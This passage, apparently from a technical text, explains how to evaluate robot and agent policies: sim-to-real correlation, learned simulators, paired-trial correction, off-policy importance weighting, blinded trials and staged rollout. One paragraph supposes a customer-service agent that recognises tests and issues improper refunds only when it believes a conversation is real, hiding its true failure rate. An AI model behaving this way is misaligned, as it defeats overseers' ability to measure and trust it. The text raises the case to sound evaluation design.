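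Zhang and colleagues tested the same policies in simulation and in the real world on tasks with soft objects, which are especially hard to simulate. Their simulator models a plush toy or a rope as many small masses connected by springs, with the stiffness fitted to a video of someone handling the object. It draws the scene with Gaussian splatting, which builds a realistic three-dimensional image from many small coloured blobs. The r for packing the toy into a box fell from 0.94 to 0.69 without the fitted stiffness, and the r for pushing a T-shaped block fell from 0.92 to 0.53 without colour correction.

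Including checkpoints from different stages of training makes a high correlation easier to achieve, since early checkpoints are often much worse than later ones. But the simulator also reproduced some declines in performance. One policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the real robot, so an engineer could have used the simulator to choose the better checkpoint. This is encouraging because training reward and ordinary simulator tests gave poor rankings of the humanoid robot's policies described earlier.

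A correlation from one study may not carry over to other robots and policies. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.402, compared with 0.924 in its developers' study. The real robot differed from the two SIMPLER was built to imitate, which may explain part of the drop. Another simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked all five policies correctly when the wording of instructions changed (ρ = 1) but had a ρ of 0 when the scene's appearance changed.

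On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered success the most, followed by new layouts. REALM, the best of the three simulators, also reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered success the most, so engineers using it to decide what to improve would have wrongly worked on layouts before unfamiliar objects.

When the study's researchers replaced a simulated banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a cucumber, the success rates changed but the policies stayed in the same order.

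It recommends training each policy briefly on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. Otherwise, unfamiliar graphics may make the policy fail for reasons that don't apply in reality. In REALM, this step raised average ρ from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved MMRV to 0.015. Too much of this training can make a policy memorise fixed movements, which hides how well it copes with change.

These rankings are uncertain because there were only five policies. For any one type of change, a random order would reach a ρ of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Each policy also had only about 45 real attempts per type of change, five for each task. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so the real order of policies with similar success rates is uncertain.

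### Simulators that learn from video

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work because someone has to model every object and surface. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It receives recent camera images and the robot's next action, and predicts the next image. The policy responds to that image with another action, and the cycle repeats.

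Small errors can build up because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) show older models in which the robot drifts out of position or details disappear. They added a little noise to the past images during training so that the network would learn to handle imperfect input. Their model can run for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on one consumer graphics card.

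Jeon and colleagues tested a learned simulator on eight policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robot trials. They started each simulated episode from the first images of a real one and let the policy act for 30 seconds. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, then scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5. All the episodes took about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

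The correlation with the real ranking was 0.989. The approximate 95% confidence interval, 0.94 to 0.998, is narrow for only eight policies. The correlation rose with more episodes, so covering many tasks and places seems to matter.

This is strong evidence that the system can rank policies across a broad mix of tasks, but the score doesn't predict how often a robot will succeed. It deliberately gives partial credit, because an object sometimes vanishes from the generated video and the policy shouldn't lose points for that. The score also depends on two neural networks, one that generates the episode and one that scores it. If the video network wrongly shows a cup staying in the gripper, the scoring network may give credit for a grasp that would have failed.

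Learned simulators' estimates of rare failures are also doubtful, because a network trained on recordings has little information about events that seldom or never occur in them.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

An evaluator who can afford some real trials can use them to correct the simulated success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose:

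1. Draw many situations at random from the intended conditions of use, and run the policy in a simulated version of each.
2. Choose some of them at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
3. In these paired trials, subtract the average simulated score from the average real score.
4. Add this difference to the average score over all the simulated episodes.

The corrected estimate is

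simulated average over all situations + (real average − simulated average) over the paired trials

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 85% of all its simulated episodes. In the paired trials, it succeeds in 82% of the simulated episodes and 70% of the real ones. The corrected success rate is

85% + (70% − 82%) = 73%

The estimate is higher than the 70% measured on the real floor because the paired situations were slightly harder than average, judging by the simulator. Even if the simulator is badly biased, the bias cancels out on average because it affects both simulated figures equally.

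The method is useful only if the simulator can tell which situations are hard. Suppose there are 100 paired trials and so many simulated episodes that the 85% is almost exact. The same averages, 82% and 70%, could come from either of these sets of results:

| Result | Strong pairing | Weak pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both worlds | 70 | 57 |
| Success only in the simulator | 12 | 25 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 13 |
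| Failure in both worlds | 18 | 5 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |

The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points. The simulator makes the estimate more precise if the pairing is strong. If it is weak, the simulated outcomes are almost unrelated to the real ones, so subtracting them adds noise. The estimate is then less precise than one from the real trials alone, and running a million more simulated episodes wouldn't help.

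The correction reduces the uncertainty only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores do:

variance(real − simulated) < variance(real)

If the simulated and real scores have the same variance, the correlation between paired scores has to be above 0.5. This correlation is across situations for one policy, and it can be much lower than the correlation across policies that most studies report.

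Zhang and colleagues' data illustrate the difference. For packing the toy, the correlation across checkpoints was 0.94. They also replayed the commands from 300 real episodes in the simulator, from the same starting positions. The overall success rates were close, at 48% in the replays and 44% in reality, but the replay's outcome differed from the real one in 62 episodes, about one in five. The correlation across episodes was only about 0.59, even though the episodes came from both good and bad checkpoints.

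Badithela and colleagues tested the correction on two policies for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. One policy had learned a single task, and the other, π0, was a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Policy and test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
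|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The third test left out the hardest starting position. Without it, π0's real scores averaged 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. The correction may therefore stop helping once a policy is good enough to deploy.

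The 25% saving is smaller than the variances suggest. For the single-task policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which could halve the number of real trials needed in a large experiment. But Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, and these are wider.

Evaluators can strengthen the pairing between simulated and real trials without running more real ones. Nobody can place a real object in exactly the intended position, so Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulated episodes from positions within a 2-centimetre square and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real world.

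Another option is to rely on the simulator only as far as the pairing justifies. In the warehouse example, the evaluator could start from the real 70% and add only a fraction, λ, of the 3-point adjustment:

70% + λ·(85% − 82%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. The best value is the covariance of the paired scores divided by the variance of the simulated ones, which is about 0.85 for the strong pairing and roughly zero for the weak one. Estimating λ from a few trials is risky. Badithela and colleagues tried a related method and found signs that its confidence intervals contained the true average less often than intended.

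The proof that the correction works assumes the paired situations are a random sample of all the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues had only about 120 real objects, so they took the extra simulated objects from an online collection. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in the simulator with copies of the real objects but 0.77 with the extra ones. The corrected estimate is then about 0.78. That may be a reasonable forecast for a wider range of objects, but the real average for the objects on the table was 0.825. In the warehouse, the engineers should choose the real errands at random from the simulated list, even if some are inconvenient to set up.

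The correction also does not help with rare failures. If 100 paired trials contain no collisions in simulation or reality, the measured difference and its standard error are both zero. The corrected collision rate would then equal the simulated one, with no apparent uncertainty, although the real rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Simulated users and tests that a model recognises

Language-model agents face a similar gap when another language model plays the customer, as in the office tasks described earlier. Suppose the simulated customers always give their booking number when asked, while many real ones can't find it. An agent that handles missing booking numbers badly would then score too well, and two agents that differ mainly in how they handle this problem might get similar scores.

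A company could apply the same correction by taking a random sample of requests, having people make some of them, and comparing the results with simulated conversations about the same requests. This could correct the average success rate for those kinds of request. The company would need a new comparison for each agent, because if an agent relies on the simulated customers' habits, its success rate may drop more than other agents' when it deals with real people.

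A model that recognises a test and behaves differently causes a harder problem. Suppose an agent issues improper refunds in 10% of the conversations that it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, its measured rate is

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

If the agent never mistakes a real customer for a test, its rate in use will be ten times the 1% measured in testing. More test conversations of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Paired trials with people would not help either if the agent could tell they were testers. To use the score as a forecast, the company would need evidence that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or a sample of conversations from actual use.

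## Testing outside the simulator with trials and logged data

Evidence from actual use can come from trials of the new policy or from records of what earlier policies did, which are cheaper. A warehouse that makes 200 deliveries a day has about 73,000 logged deliveries after running its old policy for a year. In off-policy evaluation, an evaluator uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, without running it.

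### Reweighting logged episodes

Suppose the robot makes only one decision per trip, whether to take the main aisle or the side aisle. The old policy, also called the logging policy, chose at random with known probabilities:

| | Main aisle | Side aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Importance weight (new / old) | 0.5 | 3 |
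| Logged trips | 80 | 20 |
| Average return | 60 | 80 |

The new policy would take the side aisle three times as often, so each logged trip through it counts three times. The estimated return of the new policy is

(80 × 0.5 × 60 + 20 × 3 × 80) / 100 = 72

compared with 64 for the old policy. The evaluator used similar weights earlier to correct for testing too many hard starts.

An episode with many decisions gets the product of the ratios at every step:

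weight = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities of people moving or wheels slipping in particular ways, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out.

A more precise version, called per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward separately. An action at second 30 can't affect a reward at second 10, so the weight for each reward includes only the ratios up to that moment:

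estimate for one episode = Σ γᵗ · (ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρₜ) · rₜ

where ρₜ is the ratio at step t.

In both versions, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this a coverage condition. If the old policy never used the side aisle, reweighting its records cannot provide an estimate of what happens there. Companies that plan to use their logs this way often add a small amount of random choice to the system. The warehouse could do the same wherever both options are safe, as long as its software records the probability of each choice.

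### Why a few records can dominate

Small differences between policies multiply over a long episode. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each situation, and the old policy took the same action ten times out of eleven. The ratio is 1.1 whenever they agree and zero when they don't. After 50 steps, an episode in which they agreed throughout has a weight of

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

and all the others have a weight of zero. Only about one logged episode in 117 counts at all, or eight or nine out of 1,000.

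Per-decision weights help estimate early rewards. About 386 of the 1,000 episodes still match after ten steps, so the evaluator can estimate the early time penalties fairly well. But the estimate of the 100 points for a delivery at second 50 still depends on eight or nine records.

The effective sample size measures how many records really contribute. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which uses it to monitor the training of language models, gives the standard formula:

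effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of record i. It equals the number of records if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single record has all the weight. In the aisle example it is 100² / 200 = 50, so the 100 trips are worth about 50 trips with the new policy.

A large possible weight doesn't always mean a small effective sample. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%, the largest possible weight after 50 steps is again 117. But almost no episode would get that weight, and the effective sample size would be about 61% of the number of episodes. An evaluator should therefore calculate the effective sample size for the specific policies being compared.

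Capping the largest weights makes an estimate more stable but adds bias. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes also adds a little bias, but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

### Estimates from a fitted model

Another approach is to train a model of the environment on the records and run the new policy inside it, as with the learned simulators described earlier. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, try to limit the build-up of prediction errors over long episodes by generating short stretches and joining them together.

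Fitted Q-evaluation avoids generating episodes. It trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards:

1. For each logged step, ask the new policy which action a′ it would take in the next state, s′.
2. Set the target to r + γ·Q(s′, a′), using the network's current estimate. If the policy chooses at random, average over its possible actions.
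3. Train the network to match the targets, and repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Average the estimates over the logged start states, using the new policy's first actions.

This resembles Q-learning, except that the target uses the new policy's action instead of the best one. The records still have to cover the actions the new policy would take, because the network's value estimates for actions missing from the records can be wrong by an amount that the evaluator can't easily measure.

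The doubly robust method combines a fitted model with importance weights. For a single decision, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from this formula:

estimate = model's prediction for the new policy + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)

Suppose the model correctly predicts a return of 60 for the main aisle but predicts 70 instead of 80 for the side aisle. The model alone would estimate the new policy's return as 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66. Each of the 20 logged trips through the side aisle returned 10 points more than predicted and has a weight of 3, so together they add 20 × 3 × 10 / 100 = 6, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 72. Correcting simulator scores with paired trials has the same structure.

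For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the formula at every step, working backwards from the end:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γ·Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Q̂ is the model's estimate for the logged action, V̂ is its average estimate over the new policy's actions, and Vₜ₊₁ is the corrected estimate from the next step onwards. If the logged probabilities are correct, the result is right on average even when the model is wrong. A good model reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. Even a good model doesn't remove the variance caused by random events in the environment.

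Jiang and Li also require the final estimate to use records that neither the new policy nor the model was trained on, so the engineers should set aside some delivery records before training.

### How well the estimates work

The effective sample can be very small in medical studies. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) evaluated a treatment policy on the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size was 1.9, even after they capped 47% of the individual ratios. One patient had two thirds of the total weight.

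The effective sample can be small even when episodes are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients with only two treatment decisions each, and the effective sample size was about 94. Doctors had chosen one of the six treatments for 59% of patients and another for under 2%, so there was little data on some treatments.

Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which at first suggested that a learned policy was better than the doctors (p = 0.0002 with one version of the reward). But the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which largely reflected how ill they were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). An evaluator could make a similar mistake in a warehouse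 by blaming an aisle for low returns when dispatchers had sent the hardest errands through it.

Results are more encouraging for robot arms. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied fitted Q-evaluation to camera images and used a second network to judge from the last image whether each episode succeeded. On its longest set of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with up to 520 steps per episode, the error in the estimated return was 5.63%, compared with 54.4% for the best learned video simulator. The method doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, which robot datasets rarely contain because the data come from a mix of human operators and older programs.

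Even if the old policy made random choices, its data may not be enough to evaluate a new policy that would reach situations the old one never did. In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 500 episodes from a randomised test had an effective sample size of about 1.5. Fitted Q-evaluation did no better at ranking the candidate policies, because the best one would have spent 75% of its time in conditions that the test had hardly reached. Using records from a varied set of older policies raised the effective sample size to about 57 for candidates that resembled those policies.

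No off-policy evaluation method is reliably best. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight environments, and the most consistent one came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Every method was less accurate when episodes were long or when the policy being evaluated differed greatly from the one that produced the data. Off-policy evaluation can help engineers decide which policies to try, but as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it can't validate behaviour that the logged data don't support.

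### Running a fair physical trial

To compare two policies on the real floor, an evaluator should:

1. write down what counts as success, the time limit, and the number of trials or the rule for stopping;
2. draw errands at random from those the robot will have to do;
3. run both policies on each errand, with the parcel, the shelves and the robot in the same starting positions;
4. toss a coin to decide which policy goes first;
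5. hide the identity of the policy from the people who set up, supervise and score the trial;
6. count every trial, including those that someone stopped for safety.

Random order matters because conditions change during testing. The battery runs down, the wheels warm up and the afternoon shift brings more people, all of which would affect a policy that always went second. Hiding the policy's identity prevents engineers from placing a parcel more carefully, or judging a near miss more leniently, when the policy they prefer is running. Writing the success rule after the trials can also bias the result towards that policy.

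*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) follows most of these steps. It describes tests of seven robot-arm policies at seven universities, which produced the ranking that Jeon and colleagues tried to reproduce with a learned simulator. An evaluator chose a task and a scene, and a central server assigned two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored their progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which one did better.

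RoboArena's evaluators made 612 paired comparisons of policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed better with the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results came from its own tasks. Evaluators chose the tasks freely, so the scores don't estimate success in any particular workplace.

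### What a few dozen trials can show

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a larger scale, with 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites. Most of these policies had also learned from human demonstrations. In separate tests, they trained five policies on the same demonstrations and ran each one 25 times per task. Trials that evaluators stopped because the robot might cause damage counted as failures.

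With 25 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 20 points either way. Averaging over five tasks reduces the standard error. On a low-cost arm called the SO-101, the policy GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 82.4% of trials and π0.5 in 77.6%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about −4 to 14 points, so the trials don't establish which policy is better on these tasks.

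Some results read "100.0 ± 0.0", but by the rule of three, a policy that succeeds in 25 out of 25 trials could still fail up to about 12% of the time.

Like episodes in the same building, repeated attempts with the same object aren't independent. Cui and colleagues had a robot try to pick up each of 25 objects ten times and reported a success rate of 83.2% ± 7.9 points. If the 250 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be only about ±4.6 points.

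A robot policy can rank first and still fail most of its tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' blinded comparisons, MolmoAct2 ranked first among the five specialised robot policies in all six kinds of task, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Physical trials are slow, so evaluators want to stop once the result looks clear. Stopping this way with an ordinary significance test produces too many false positives. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of trials, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 19%.

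A sequential test allows the evaluator to look after every trial. One simple version for paired trials uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 1.4 if the new policy wins the pair and by 0.6 if it loses.
3. Conclude that the new policy is better if the score ever reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, each wins half of these pairs, so the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1. The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks it.

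Nine wins in a row would be enough to stop the test, as would 12 wins and two losses. The multipliers suit a new policy that wins about 70% of the pairs, and the test then takes roughly 40 pairs on average. The evaluator has to choose the multipliers beforehand but can abandon the test at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The estimated advantage when the test stops will usually be too large, because a lucky streak ends the test sooner. A further set of trials gives a fairer estimate.

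Choosing which policies to compare next can also reduce the number of trials needed. Nguyen and colleagues mainly compared pairs whose order was most uncertain. They reached about 90% agreement with their final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs at random took about 1,000.

### Introducing a policy in stages

Trials cover a limited number of situations, so a company can reduce the risk by handing control to a new policy gradually. For example, before RoboArena sends a new policy to its evaluators, a specially trained person tests it in several scenes and stands ready to intervene.

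The warehouse could proceed as follows. The last column shows the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no recorded failures.

| Stage | What it can detect | Clean record | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new policy receives live sensor data, but the old one drives | Software crashes, slow responses, strange choices in ordinary situations | No deliveries of its own | No limit |
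| One robot on quiet shifts, with a person ready to stop it | Frequent failures, and problems caused by the policy's own actions | 300 deliveries | 1% |
| All robots and shifts, with monitoring | Rarer failures, interactions between robots, gradual decline | 6,000 deliveries | 0.05% |

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the new policy's choices are not carried out, so nobody sees their consequences. If the new policy would have turned left where the old policy turned right, the log records the disagreement but not what would have happened after a left turn. Shadow mode therefore has the same coverage problem as off-policy evaluation.

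A limited trial reveals those consequences only under the conditions in which it runs, so a bound of 1% from quiet shifts doesn't apply to the busiest hour. Assigning errands at random to the old and new policies makes the comparison fair. The engineers should decide in advance which events will make them restore the old policy. A sequential test lets them check for a decline every day.

In *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller in a simulator to keep high-altitude balloons near a target. The balloons, which the company Loon used to provide internet access, could steer only by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. The controller did better than Loon's existing one both in the simulator and in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean. The experiment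 is good evidence of ordinary performance, but it was too short and local to show much about rare weather elsewhere.

### How far driverless cars would have to drive

For very rare failures, even wide use takes a long time to provide evidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would need to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The rate for people in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths at all, showing a rate no higher than this at 95% confidence takes

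3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered a large part of this distance. Their software is only partly the product of reinforcement learning, but the same statistics apply. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They estimated that crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. By September 2025, the company's published total had reached 127 million miles.

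At the human rate, 127 million miles of driving would cause about 1.4 deaths on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths over this distance would be weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, so the same mileage provides much stronger evidence about injury rates.

### When earlier evidence no longer applies

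These calculations treat all the miles as tests of the same driver, but companies update their software regularly. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, because retraining also affects the network's behaviour in other situations. If the warehouse robots completed 73,000 deliveries without an injury, but only the last 6,000 with the current policy, the bound for the current policy is 0.05%, not 0.004%. The older deliveries count only to the extent that the engineers can show the update didn't make injuries more likely.

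Showing this is still an open problem in industry. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked engineers at a car company about their main difficulties testing automated driving. One of their 12 questions was how to build safety evidence that remains usable across rapid software updates. The engineers also saw promise in searching for situations where two versions of the software behave differently, much like the earlier comparison of ACAS X with its predecessor. Such a search could direct new trials to the situations the update affects most.

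Earlier evidence becomes weaker when conditions change. Nguyen and colleagues ranked their trained policies on different robots and sets of tasks, and the rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A warehouse that buys a new model of robot should therefore repeat its physical trials, even if it installs the same policy.
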